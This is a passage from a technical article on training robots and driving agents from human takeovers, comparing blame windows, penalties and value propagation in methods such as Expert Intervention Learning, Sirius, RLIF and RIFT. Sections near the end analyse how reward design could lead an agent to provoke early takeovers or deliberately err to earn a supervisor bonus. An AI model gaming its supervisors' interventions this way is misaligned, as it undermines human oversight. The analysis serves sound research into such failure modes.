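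The formal result also covers only a single correction. When the computer could overrule players often, Stockfish's moves became the better choice because the player made fewer of the later decisions. For players rated 2400, Stockfish's moves were better once the computer overruled more than about 5% of moves, while for players rated 800, the player-specific moves remained better up to about 50%. Similarly, if a supervisor keeps the wheel for the rest of the drive, the outcome depends on the supervisor's driving, so the agent's own value is the wrong estimate of how the drive will end.

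### Matching the standard to the purpose

To prevent the error, a designer should look at the first error or at the loss under the agent's own policy, both of which identify step 8. A designer who used the best-play losses would spend most of the effort on steps 13 and 14, which the car would never reach if it steered properly at step 8.

The own-policy loss is of little use for teaching recovery because it is zero at every step of the drift, even though the agent failed to correct the drift at each one. The best-play losses include these missing corrections, but the step with the largest loss isn't necessarily the best place to teach. A lesson that starts in state 9 can save 98% of drives, compared with only 30% for one that starts in state 14.

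*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares prevention with recovery in a text game where a language model carries out household tasks, such as heating an egg. A program with full knowledge of the game computes the shortest route to finishing the task from any point. A "pivotal mistake" is an action that lengthens this route or makes the task impossible. This definition is a form of the best-play standard, measured in turns.

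The researchers replayed 72 failed runs that contained such a mistake. With no help, 8% of the replays succeeded. Correcting the first pivotal mistake raised this to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place but choosing the right action on the next two turns raised it to 58%, so recovery worked almost as well as prevention. In many real tasks, mistakes are harder to undo than in this game. A person can put down the wrong object and fetch another, but a car in state 15 cannot recover.

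The same paper shows why blaming the right action may not be enough. The researchers trained the model with a standard method in which a better-informed copy of the model grades each response. The typical probability of repeating the pivotal mistake fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the model didn't learn the correct action, which still had a probability under 1% at every such turn they examined. The share of tasks that failed after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%.

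Judging a supervisor requires knowing the benefit of the takeover, which is the chance of success with the supervisor driving minus the chance with the agent driving. If the supervisor drives perfectly, the benefit is 0.10 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.30 for C. C waited four steps longer than B, which reduced the benefit by 0.65. A's takeover was unnecessary on nine drives out of ten, but it was still sensible if a crash is more than ten times as bad as a takeover. For a real person, the calculation should use that person's driving, which may be much worse than a perfect driver's.

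The choice of standard also determines when a simulated supervisor steps in. In one model that Luo and colleagues use for RLIF, the supervisor takes over with high probability, such as 0.95, when a reference value function scores the supervisor's action higher than the agent's by more than a threshold δ. With the best-play figures and δ = 0.05, the supervisor first reacts at step 11, because the losses at steps 8 to 10 don't exceed the threshold. With δ = 0.25, it first reacts at step 13. If the reference is the agent's own policy, it reacts at step 8 under either threshold. An experimenter can therefore build a takeover delay into a simulation by choosing how to score actions.

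### Finding the decisive step in failed software agents

Researchers who study language-model agents have tried to find the decisive step by reading the record of a failed run. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures in a benchmark called Who&When, and three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic method in 2025 found the exact step in 14.2% of cases.

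Accuracy has since improved. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace the failure back along these links. It finds the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When failures and comes within three steps in 71.7%. On 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, it finds the exact step in 80.3%.

The higher figure probably overstates how well such methods handle ordinary failures. Who&When Pro contains failures created by inserting errors into runs, and Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that the inserted errors leave recognisable traces. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-based classifier that scored each step's reasoning in isolation picked out the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. On 55 failures from another benchmark, which agents had made without inserted errors, the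 same kind of classifier was right in only 20.0% of cases. The language model GPT-4.1, which could read all the turns so far, was right in 54.5%.

People also disagree about the correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts differed on the step responsible in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Agreement was much higher in *TRAJDEBUG*, where it reached 0.91 for tasks that involve dealing with a user and 0.67 for longer programming tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The instructions may explain part of the gap. The *TRAJDEBUG* annotators looked for one mistake under a shared definition, whereas the experts in the other study could mark any number of steps and decide for themselves what a correct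 run would look like.

Some failures may have no decisive step. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) argues that agents fail through gradual drift, in which each departure from the usual sequence of tool calls makes another more likely. In such a run, any choice of a single step to blame is arbitrary.

Shen and colleagues used measurement instead of judgement to find the decisive step in 47 failed runs of a coding agent. They restarted the agent from many points in each run and counted how often it went on to succeed, which estimates V^π at each point. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in V^π. Four language models then read the same runs and named the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step, and about 66% of the steps they labelled showed no measured drop in the agent's chance of success.

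Different standards could explain much of this mismatch. The models searched for the first mistake, but a mistake that the agent usually repairs does not lower the agent's chance of success. The measurement may also have missed some small drops. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, the typical random error in the difference in success rate can reach about 0.18, so the measurement reliably rules out only large drops.

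The measured values were nevertheless more useful for deciding when to abandon a run and start again. In a calculation from the recorded runs, restarting at the point those values indicated raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at a step that a language model had labelled did not improve it.

These measurements took an average of 331 restarts per failed run, and they work only if the researchers can restore the exact earlier situation. Even with software, Shen and colleagues managed this for 70 of the 94 runs they tried. Nobody can return a real car hundreds of times to state 8, so a system that learns from takeovers on the road has to estimate the blame from what it recorded.

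## What happens when a fixed stretch before the takeover is marked as bad?

The simplest way to estimate blame from a recording is to treat a fixed number of steps before every takeover as suspect. This stretch is called the blame window. The method needs no replays and no estimate of the car's chances, but it works well only if people take over after roughly the same delay each time.

Three robot-learning methods from 2020 to 2022 handle the steps before a takeover differently. Expert Intervention Learning marks them as bad, Sirius leaves them out of training, and Intervention Weighted Regression copies them like any other robot action.

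### Counting back from the takeover

Suppose the supervisor takes over at step t and the window is w steps long. It then covers steps t − w to t − 1. If d is the takeover delay, the window contains the first error only when

1 ≤ d ≤ w

The marked window covers the w steps before the takeover, which comes d steps after the error. If d is between zero and w, the window contains the d steps after the error and w − d harmless steps from before it. If d is zero or negative, meaning the takeover comes no later than the error, all w steps are harmless. If d is greater than w, the window contains only steps from after the error.

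In the example drive, the steering error comes at step 8, and supervisors A, B and C take over at steps 7, 10 and 14.

| Window | A (delay -1) | B (delay 2) | C (delay 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | steps 5 to 6: 2 harmless | steps 8 to 9: the error, 1 drift | steps 12 to 13: 2 drift, error missed |
| 5 steps | steps 2 to 6: 5 harmless | steps 5 to 9: the error, 3 harmless, 1 drift | steps 9 to 13: 5 drift, error missed |
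| 6 steps | steps 1 to 6: 6 harmless | steps 4 to 9: the error, 4 harmless, 1 drift | steps 8 to 13: the error, 5 drift |
| 10 steps | steps 1 to 6: 6 harmless | steps 1 to 9: the error, 7 harmless, 1 drift | steps 4 to 13: the error, 4 harmless, 5 drift |

A two-step window fits B exactly, and a six-step window fits C exactly. Six steps is the shortest length that includes the error in both B and C, but it marks four harmless steps in B and six in A. No length works for A, because its recording contains no error.

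As the window gets longer, the number of harmless steps marked as bad grows faster than the number of errors caught. Suppose that delays of 1 to 10 steps between error and takeover are equally likely. A five-step window includes half of the errors and an average of one harmless step per takeover. A ten-step window includes all of the errors but an average of 4.5 harmless steps. If half of the takeovers are anticipatory, the five-step window includes an error in a quarter of cases, and its average number of harmless steps rises to three.

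Some of these mistakes cancel out over many drives. Suppose B watches 100 drives, and the car runs close to the lane edge in all of them but makes the steering error in only ten. With a five-step window, training marks the steps near the lane edge as bad in ten drives and leaves them unmarked in the other 90. It marks the steering error as bad every time, so the two are easy to tell apart. But if A takes over on every drive as soon as the car nears the edge, training marks steps 5 and 6 as bad in all 100 drives, and more data from A will repeat the mistake.

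### Expert Intervention Learning

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning. In this method, the agent tries only to stay within the states and actions that the supervisor finds good enough, even if it drives differently from the supervisor.

The agent learns a score Q(s, a) for each action in each state. A high score means that the action is undesirable, so the agent picks the action with the lowest score. Each recording provides three kinds of constraint on the scores, where B is a fixed threshold:

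1. Steps before the blame window are good enough, so Q(s, a) ≤ B.
2. Steps inside the window are bad, so Q(s, a) > B.
3. The supervisor's action is better than any alternative a′ in the same state, so Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′).

The designer can also mark the first few states under the supervisor's control as bad, since the car may still be in trouble then. The supervisor's actions in those states remain examples to copy.

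Training replaces the constraints with losses, which are zero when the scores satisfy a constraint and grow with the size of the violation:

good enough: max(0, Q(s, a) − B)

bad: max(0, B − Q(s, a))

supervisor's action: the sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

The total loss is the sum of the first two terms plus λ times the third, where λ sets the weight on copying the supervisor. The experiments used B = 0 and λ = 1. Each round of training uses all the recordings so far, as in DAgger.

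Suppose the score is −0.4 at every step from 5 to 9 and B takes over at step 10. With a five-step window, each of these steps adds 0.4 to the loss, and training pushes all five scores up. Training treats the steering error at step 8 the same way as the harmless driving at steps 5 to 7.

An error that falls outside the window is labeled good enough, which is worse than leaving it unlabeled. With the same window, C's takeover puts step 8 among the good-enough steps. If the agent had already learned a correct score of 0.3 for the steering error, that score would add 0.3 to the loss, and training would push it down.

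Spencer and colleagues call the score Q, but it does not estimate future reward. No equation links the score in one state to the score in the next, so training cannot directly pass blame from step 9 back to step 8. Blame can spread only between states that look alike to the agent.

#### What the guarantee covers

The journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), proves that one of the policies produced during training has nearly as low a loss on the collected data as the best fixed policy. This holds even if the only feedback is an emergency stop, with no corrective driving to copy. The loss is measured against the labels, so if the window marks the lane edge as bad, a policy that avoids lane edges satisfies the guarantee.

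The paper also explains why copying corrections may not prevent errors. In its example, an agent at a fork can go left or right. Whenever it goes left, the supervisor takes over and shows it the way out. HG-DAgger, which trains only on the supervisor's actions, learns the way out perfectly. But it has no example from the fork, so it may go left and need rescuing every time. Expert Intervention Learning marks the left turn as bad, which gives the agent a reason to go right.

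#### Why the window was 15 steps long

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car. At each moment, the car chose one of 64 short paths, each covering the next 15 steps, or about three metres. It drove the first step of the chosen path and then chose again. The car could therefore choose a path into a wall several steps before it got near the wall.

The researchers set the blame window to 15 steps to match this planning distance. They argue that the car usually reaches a bad state after planning towards it for about that long, and that people react much faster. This reasoning makes sense for a car that plans ahead, but it applies less well to an agent that chooses a single steering angle at each step, because its action at step 5 contains no plan for step 8.

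The choice also fits poorly with the paper's assumption about supervisors. If a person takes over as soon as the car leaves the good-enough set, nearly all of the preceding 15 steps must have been good enough. In the simulations, the supervisor was a program that scored the car's current action and took over when the score passed a limit. The method then marked as bad a series of steps that had just scored within that limit. The method still needed less data than HG-DAgger, DAgger or behaviour cloning, so such labels can evidently be useful even when they contradict the supervisor's standard. The score depended on only a few features averaged along the planned path, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which probably limited the damage from individual wrong labels.

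#### Results on the real car

On the physical car, the researchers trained each method to take a sharp right turn. Every method started with the same very poor settings and one complete example, then went through 24 rounds of up to 70 steps. The table shows how many steps each needed before it consistently avoided collisions, and how it drove at the end. Jerkiness measures how quickly the steering angle changes.

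| Driver | Steps driven by the person | Total steps | Final jerkiness | Average distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions in half as many steps as Expert Intervention Learning and kept slightly further from obstacles, but Expert Intervention Learning drove with 38% less jerkiness. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger trains mostly on abrupt rescues and copies their style, while Expert Intervention Learning also learns from the smooth driving that the supervisor did not interrupt.

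This explanation is plausible, but it attributes much of the result to the good-enough labels. The experiment doesn't include a version without the bad labels, so it can't show how much the blame window contributed.

One reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' 2020 paper asked what would happen if a poorly chosen window mislabelled some of the data, and another pointed out that the right length might differ between supervisors. The published paper states that with a poor choice of window, performance declines smoothly towards that of HG-DAgger, but it reports no test of different lengths. The claim is doubtful because HG-DAgger discards the agent's steps, whereas a badly placed window labels errors as good and good driving as bad.

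The journal version added an experiment with an inconsistent supervisor. In a simulated racing game, a neural network controlled when to take over, and it often scored similar-looking scenes very differently. Expert Intervention Learning learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. The researchers attribute this to bad states being labelled good and good states bad. HG-DAgger doesn't use these labels and also stopped improving, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation.

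In another simulation, the researchers varied how readily the supervisor took over. The car learned best with a moderately eager supervisor. A very eager one kept the car out of situations it could learn from, while a very patient one gave it almost no feedback. The window stayed at 15 steps, so the test doesn't show whether the car would have learned better from either of these supervisors with a different window length.

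### Copying the steps before a takeover

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called Intervention Weighted Regression, which has no blame window. It puts the person's actions in one collection and the robot's in another, draws equally from both during training, and copies everything it draws.

If the robot has made 9,000 steps and the person 1,000, each of the person's steps counts nine times as much as one of the robot's. The researchers expect people to take over at bottlenecks, the parts of a task that need a precise sequence of movements, such as pushing a pod into a coffee machine. Giving extra weight to the person's steps teaches the robot how to get through these bottlenecks. Copying the robot's own steps keeps the new policy close to the old one, which makes it less likely to fail in new ways.

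In the example drive, this method copies everything the car did before the takeover, including the steering error in the recordings of B and C. One might expect this to do serious harm, but the method worked well on two tasks with a simulated robot arm:

| Training method | Threading a rod through a ring | Using a coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
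| Intervention Weighted Regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The figures are success rates after three rounds of takeovers, averaged over three training runs for each person. One person supervised the first task and three supervised the second. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained both methods on the recordings collected with HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression still reached 87.3% and 85.6%, so its advantage didn't depend on having better recordings.

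The balance between the two collections also mattered. Success at threading fell to 74.7% when all the steps were mixed together without extra weight for the person's. The robot's mistakes are probably tolerable when they are rare among its own steps and the corrections are weighted much more heavily.

### Leaving them out

Sirius, a system for robots that keep learning while they work, adds a blame window to this approach. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, divide the recordings into four classes and give each class a share of the training. The weight of a single step is

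w = share in training / share in the recordings

The human takeovers get half of the training, and the 15 robot steps before each takeover get none. Complete human demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other steps get whatever remains. The following figures are invented to show how this works:

| Class | Share in the recordings | Share in training | Weight of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
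| Human demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Human takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot steps in the window | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

The policy then learns by behaviour cloning, with each step's contribution multiplied by its weight. A step with a weight of zero has no effect on training.

Sirius uses the same window length as Expert Intervention Learning but for a different reason. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took about two seconds on average to react, or roughly 15 robot actions. But if delays are spread evenly around 15 steps, a 15-step window will miss nearly half of the errors. To catch nine errors in ten, the window would have to be at least as long as the delay in nine takeovers out of ten.

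In the example drive, each step lasts half a second, so a two-second window covers four steps. For B, the window covers steps 6 to 9, which include the steering error. For C, it covers steps 10 to 13 and misses the error, which stays among the ordinary robot steps. The policy therefore learns to copy the error, though with a low weight.

#### Testing the window

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four robot-arm tasks, two in simulation and two on real hardware. They report that it beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. The comparison with Intervention Weighted Regression doesn't isolate the effect of the window, because Sirius also preserves the share of the human demonstrations. Only one person supervised each task, and each real-robot result comes from a single training run.

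A separate test on the two simulated tasks is more informative. The researchers treated the steps in the window as ordinary robot steps and changed nothing else. Success fell on both tasks, which is fairly direct evidence that leaving out the steps before a takeover helps. But they only compared a 15-step window with no window, so a window of five or 30 steps might have worked better.

We also don't know which of the 15 steps were worth dropping. The benefit may have come from dropping one or two bad movements. The other steps may have been harmless, and dropping them may have had no noticeable effect because the robot had plenty of similar examples.

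#### Twelve people, one window

In the longer journal version of *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024) had 12 university students supervise a simulated arm that fits a nut onto a column. Each student gave 50 demonstrations and then supervised 150 attempts. Only four had controlled a robot remotely before.

The students averaged between 1.79 and 5.15 takeovers per attempt, and their average takeover lasted between about 7 and about 24 steps. The researchers didn't measure how long each student waited after an error, so we can't tell from the study how well the window fitted each one. Since the students differed so much in these other habits, they are unlikely to have all waited equally long.

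On average, an attempt lasted about 186 steps and had 2.8 takeovers. The robot was in control for 68% of the steps, or about 126. Windows of 15 steps would remove up to 42 of these, a third of the robot's driving. It's unlikely that all 42 were bad.

Even so, Sirius outperformed Intervention Weighted Regression and ordinary behaviour cloning on the students' combined recordings, so a crude window can evidently be useful with a mixed group of supervisors. The quality of the supervision still mattered a great deal, since policies trained on one student's data succeeded between 44.8% and 72.7% of the time, depending on the student.

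### Marking a step as bad and declining to copy it

Expert Intervention Learning and Sirius can train an agent differently even when they use the same window on the same recording. Marking a step as bad gives the agent a reason to avoid that action in similar situations, whereas the agent learns nothing from a step that is left out of training.

The difference matters most when the marked steps were harmless. When A takes over at step 7, a five-step window covers steps 2 to 6. Sirius loses five examples of normal driving, but it can learn the same thing from other drives in which nobody took over. Expert Intervention Learning pushes the agent away from what it did in those five steps, and it needs enough contrary examples to cancel the effect.

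When the error is real, marking the examples as bad has an advantage over dropping them. Suppose the car makes the steering error on one drive in ten. If Sirius drops the faulty examples, the policy still learns the correct steering from the other nine drives. But if the car makes the error on every drive, Sirius drops every example of what the car does at step 8. Unless a person has demonstrated that stretch, the policy has to generalize from similar situations and may choose the same wrong action again. A bad label would at least count against that action.

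Marking an action as bad doesn't identify the right one either. Expert Intervention Learning still works on the robot car because the agent picks the lowest-scoring of only 64 paths, so raising the score of a bad path makes it choose another. An agent with a continuous range of steering angles may switch to a slightly different angle that is also wrong.

A window designed for one treatment may therefore be wrong for the other. A long window is acceptable if the steps are only left out and there are enough other examples, but a shorter one is safer if the steps are marked as bad and some takeovers are anticipatory. The loss in Expert Intervention Learning limits the damage somewhat, since it stops pushing a score further once the score has passed the threshold B.

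In one comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning method, Implicit Q-Learning, on the Sirius recordings. The reward was -0.25 for each step in the window before a takeover, 0.25 for each step under human control and 1 for finishing the task. This version did much worse than Sirius, but better than the same method with a reward only for success.

This doesn't show that bad labels are worse than omission, because the two methods differ in many other ways. The researchers note that it is hard to learn which states are dangerous when every recording ends in success because a person always rescues the robot. The rewards may have added to the problem. Ignoring the discount, 15 steps in the window bring a total penalty of 3.75, but a takeover of about 15 steps then adds back almost the same amount. A state that leads to a takeover could therefore look nearly as good as one that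 doesn't.

### Rewriting the actions instead

A late takeover also leaves the system without a correct action for the moment the person should have acted. The system can fill this gap by keeping the last few steps in memory and, when a takeover comes, replacing their recorded actions with a gradual transition to the person's first action.

Suppose the car steers straight at step 5, and B's first action, at step 10, is to steer 10 degrees back towards the middle of the lane. Spreading the change evenly gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 degrees for steps 6 to 9. The training data then contain a 6-degree correction at step 8, where the car made its error. This gives the policy an action to copy, which neither a bad label nor an omitted step can do.

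The method also does less harm when a takeover is anticipatory. If A steers 5 degrees towards the middle at step 7, the method turns steps 3 to 6 into corrections of 1 to 4 degrees. The car learns to keep slightly further from the edge than necessary, which is a milder mistake than learning that its driving was bad.

The method still depends on how far back it reaches. If C begins an emergency swerve of 30 degrees at step 14, a five-step memory changes steps 10 to 13 and provides no correction for step 8. It also teaches the car to swerve hard early in the drift, when a small movement would have been enough. The new actions are also untested guesses. If the car had steered differently at step 6, it would have been somewhere else at step 7. For a robot hand, a point halfway between open and closed may not be a useful action.

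Spencer and colleagues mention that splitting the policy into two levels is another way to allow for reaction time. The upper level predicts where the car should be a few steps later, and the lower level chooses the action that will take it there. The target position depends less on exactly when the person reacted. For example, if B brings the car back to the middle of the lane by step 13, that position is a sensible target for a car at step 8 or step 10, even though the right steering differs between them.

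Researchers could also fit the window to each supervisor. Spencer and colleagues suggest inferring its length from how a person gives feedback, but they didn't test this. MILE, a 2025 method by Korkmaz and Bıyık, uses no window and models the person's decision to take over at each step. Either approach would handle a consistently slow supervisor better than a fixed 15-step window. Neither solves the problem of a person who takes over early on one drive and late on the next, unless something in the recording distinguishes the early takeover from the late one.

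## What happens when one step is penalised and learning carries the blame back?

A designer who uses a blame window must decide in advance how far back to look. With reinforcement learning, the designer can instead penalise one step near the takeover, and training then estimates from all the recordings which earlier actions tend to lead to that step.

### A penalty just before the takeover

RLIF, the 2023 method by Luo and colleagues, needs no reward for the task itself. It works as follows:

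1. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on all the data so far.
2. Let the policy act while a person watches.
3. If the person takes over at step t, give step t − 1 a reward of -1. Give every other step 0.
4. Let the person drive for a few steps if they wish, then return control to the policy. This can happen several times in one attempt.
5. Add all the steps to the data, whoever was in control, and go back to step 1.

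The reward of -1 is called a takeover penalty. The data include driving by the person and by older policies, so the learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy would not choose. Luo and colleagues used an existing algorithm, RLPD, without changing it.

Penalising one step is the same as using a blame window of length one. The penalised step is the first error only if the takeover delay is exactly one step. With any longer delay, the method relies on training to carry the blame back to that error.

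### Carrying the penalty back through the drive

The value of an action depends on the value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that training has only one recording of the example drive, and that no further penalties follow the takeover. The values are then:

| Step | A takes over at step 7 | B takes over at step 10 | C takes over at step 14 |
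|---|---|---|---|
| 5, near the edge | -0.90 | -0.66 | -0.43 |
| 6, near the edge | -1.00 | -0.73 | -0.48 |
| 7, near the edge | – | -0.81 | -0.53 |
| 8, steering error | – | -0.90 | -0.59 |
| 9, drift | – | -1.00 | -0.66 |
| 13, drift | – | – | -1.00 |

The steering error gets less of the blame the longer the supervisor waits, and none in A's recording, where it never appears.

With a single recording, carrying the blame back is little better than blaming a window of steps, with less blame for those further from the penalised step. In B's recording, the harmless driving at step 7 gets -0.81, almost as much blame as the error.

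More recordings help because they let training compare actions. The agent prefers the action with the highest value in its current state, so the penalty counts against an action only if another action in that state would avoid the takeover, delay it or make it less likely.

Suppose that by step 9, B has already decided to take over whatever the car does. Every action at step 9 then has a value of -1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. At step 8, the steering error has a value of -0.9, while correct steering has a value of 0 because it leads to a drive without a takeover. Once the agent has learned to steer correctly, the value of state 8 is 0, and the value of driving straight at step 7 becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0. The harmless steps before the error therefore no longer have negative values, whereas a five-step window would keep marking them as bad.

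This depends on having recordings of drives without the steering error. If the car makes the error on one drive in ten, the agent can learn from the other nine that driving near the edge usually ends well. If the car makes it on every drive, the agent has to try a different action at step 8 before it can learn that another action is better.

Learning can also remove the blame from the error. Suppose B would not have taken over if the agent had corrected the drift at step 9. The correction then has a value of 0, so the value of state 9 rises to 0 as the agent learns to make the correction. The steering error leads to state 9, so the error's value also rises to 0. The agent then has no reason to avoid the error, as long as it corrects the drift before B reacts.

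Early in training, when the agent can't yet recover from the drift, its values resemble the own-policy standard, which blames step 8. As it learns to recover, its values move towards the best-play standard, which gives most of the blame to later steps. They differ from both standards because the agent is trying to avoid takeovers rather than crashes.

Comparing actions doesn't help with A. If A always takes over after the car has spent two steps near the edge, the agent can avoid the takeover by moving to the middle of the lane, so driving near the edge is still marked as bad, as it is with a fixed window. If the road is so narrow that every action leaves the car near the edge, all actions are equally bad, and the penalty doesn't help the agent choose between them.

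### Choosing among the policies that avoid takeovers

Pronovost and colleagues prove a general version of this result for tasks in which at least one policy avoids every takeover. In each state, some actions still allow the agent to finish without a takeover, while the others make one possible or certain. The policies with the fewest takeovers are exactly those that never choose an action from the second group.

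Under this penalty, these policies all get a total reward of 0, whether or not they complete the task. RLIF's learning algorithm also favours varied actions, but this doesn't help it choose the policy that completes the task.

Pronovost and colleagues therefore propose Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which starts from an existing policy, usually a cloned one, and charges the agent for departing from it. The agent maximises the discounted sum of

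−(chance of a takeover) − ω × (distance from the starting policy)

where ω sets the strength of the charge. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of action probabilities differ. If two actions both avoid a takeover, the agent prefers the one that the starting policy was more likely to choose.

In a simulated lunar landing task where the supervisor stepped in without delay, RIFT succeeded in 99% of attempts and RLIF in 62%. In a task where a two-legged robot had to run forwards, RLIF learned to bounce up and down while moving slowly, whereas RIFT ran faster. The supervisors in these tests were programs. RIFT's advantage also depends on a useful starting policy. When it started from a policy trained only to avoid takeovers, which had a success rate of nearly 50%, RIFT barely changed that policy's performance.

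### How much worse than the best policy can RLIF be?

Luo and colleagues base their answer on the supervisor model described earlier, in which a gap in value triggers the takeover:

P(takeover) = β if Q^ref(s, supervisor's action) > Q^ref(s, agent's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Q^ref represents the supervisor's judgement, which can be better than their driving, δ is the gap they tolerate, and β is close to 1.

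Under this assumption, they prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

V* − V^RLIF ≤ min(V* − V^ref, V* − V^exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here V* is the value of the best policy for the real task, V^ref is the value of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement, and V^exp is the value of the supervisor's own driving. The limit depends on the smaller of the two shortfalls, V* − V^ref and V* − V^exp. The last term grows with the supervisor's tolerance and with ε, which measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the supervisor's driving or judgement. The corresponding limit for DAgger uses only V* − V^exp.

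For example, suppose the best policy has a value of 9, the policy behind the supervisor's judgement 8.5, and the supervisor's driving 5. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the last term is 0.1. The shortfall is then at most 0.6 for RLIF and at most 4.1 for DAgger.

A lower limit on the loss doesn't guarantee better performance on a given task, although Luo and colleagues show with a small example that a policy can reach both limits. The assumption can also describe a supervisor who takes over late because each bad action does too little harm to exceed δ, but not one who is slow to react, because the chance of a takeover depends only on the current state and the agent's action there. For the same reason, it can explain A's foresight only as chance.

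### Testing whether the timing matters

Luo and colleagues compared supervisors who followed the value-gap rule with supervisors who took over at random. The simulated tasks were turning a pen in a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one leg. The supervisors were programs of different skill. Scores are scaled so that a reference expert gets 100.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, value-gap takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
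|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF did better with value-gap takeovers in every row, most clearly when the supervisor was weak. Even with a supervisor that could barely hop, it trained a policy that slightly outperformed the reference expert. HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor, did far worse with weak supervisors.

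Some of the scores with random takeovers are surprisingly high, given that random timing carries no information about mistakes. This is possibly because the penalty falls only on the agent's steps, not the supervisor's, so training could favour the supervisor's actions even when takeovers are random. The walking scores fit this explanation, since they fall from 107 to 19 as the supervisor gets worse, but the hopping scores fit it less well. The scores with random takeovers also varied widely, with a spread of 50 points for a walking supervisor of middling skill.

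RLIF did not do best in every comparison. With the best supervisor on the walking task, a version of HG-DAgger in which the supervisor took over at random on 85% of steps scored 113. Copying the supervisor, as HG-DAgger does, works fine when the supervisor is skilled and takes over often.

The value-gap supervisors had the kind of judgement that the method assumes. RLIF's performance fell when the researchers gave the supervisor a worse reference value function.

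Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned from camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in 100% of test attempts after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets and pauses. It also learned to unfold a cloth by hooking it and pulling it open, and succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

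These results show that a person's takeovers can be informative enough to train a robot, at least when an experienced user supervises it. The researchers didn't measure the person's delays, so the results don't show how well the takeovers matched the value-gap rule. RLIF failed to learn with the four supervisors in *Q-OIL*, on different tasks and with different training budgets, so it is hard to predict how well it will work with a new supervisor.

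### Does a takeover end the episode?

An episode is one attempt at the task. When a supervisor ends one with an emergency stop, the obvious choice is to signal to the learning algorithm that the episode has ended. Pronovost and colleagues found that this signal can make an agent avoid takeovers, even without a penalty.

Let e be 1 if the supervisor took over and 0 otherwise. If the takeover ends the episode, training moves the value of the agent's last action towards

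−e

If training treats the takeover only as a break in the recording, the target is

−e + γV(s′)

which includes the rewards the agent could have expected if it had carried on from the next state. Reinforcement learning researchers call the first choice termination and the second truncation.

Suppose a car gets a reward of 0.1 for every step of normal driving and no penalty for takeovers. With γ = 0.9, its future rewards are worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. With truncation, the last step before a takeover is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, the same as any other step. With termination, it is worth 0.1, because the car loses all later rewards. Termination therefore lowers the step's value by 0.9, almost as much as a penalty of −1 would.

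Pronovost and colleagues tested this in the lunar landing task with RIFT's penalty set to zero. The agent should have kept its original behaviour, because nothing in its reward discouraged takeovers. With termination, it still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore use truncation, which also leaves the task's dynamics unchanged, as their proofs require.

The effect can reverse if all the rewards are zero or negative, as in RLIF. Suppose an unskilled agent expects future penalties worth -2. With truncation, a takeover now is worth -1 + 0.9 × (-2) = -2.8. With termination, it is worth only -1, because the later penalties no longer count. The agent could then learn to provoke an early takeover. Researchers who report a penalty of -1 therefore also need to report what happens to the episode afterwards.

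### Rewarding the supervisor's actions

A designer can reward the supervisor's actions, rather than penalise the agent, so that the agent tries those actions more often. Q-OIL adds a bonus b to every step that a person controls. It uses a bonus instead of strict copying because people's corrections had often turned out to be poor. Unlike RLIF, Q-OIL also needs a reward for completing the task.

The bonus can spread back to the steps that caused the takeover. Suppose B's first action at step 10 earns a bonus of 0.5. If training carries it back with a discount of 0.9 per step, the drift at step 9 gets 0.45 and the steering error gets about 0.41. The agent could then learn to make the error because it leads to a takeover and a bonus.

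Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics, which are networks that estimate Q. The task critic learns only from the reward for completing the task:

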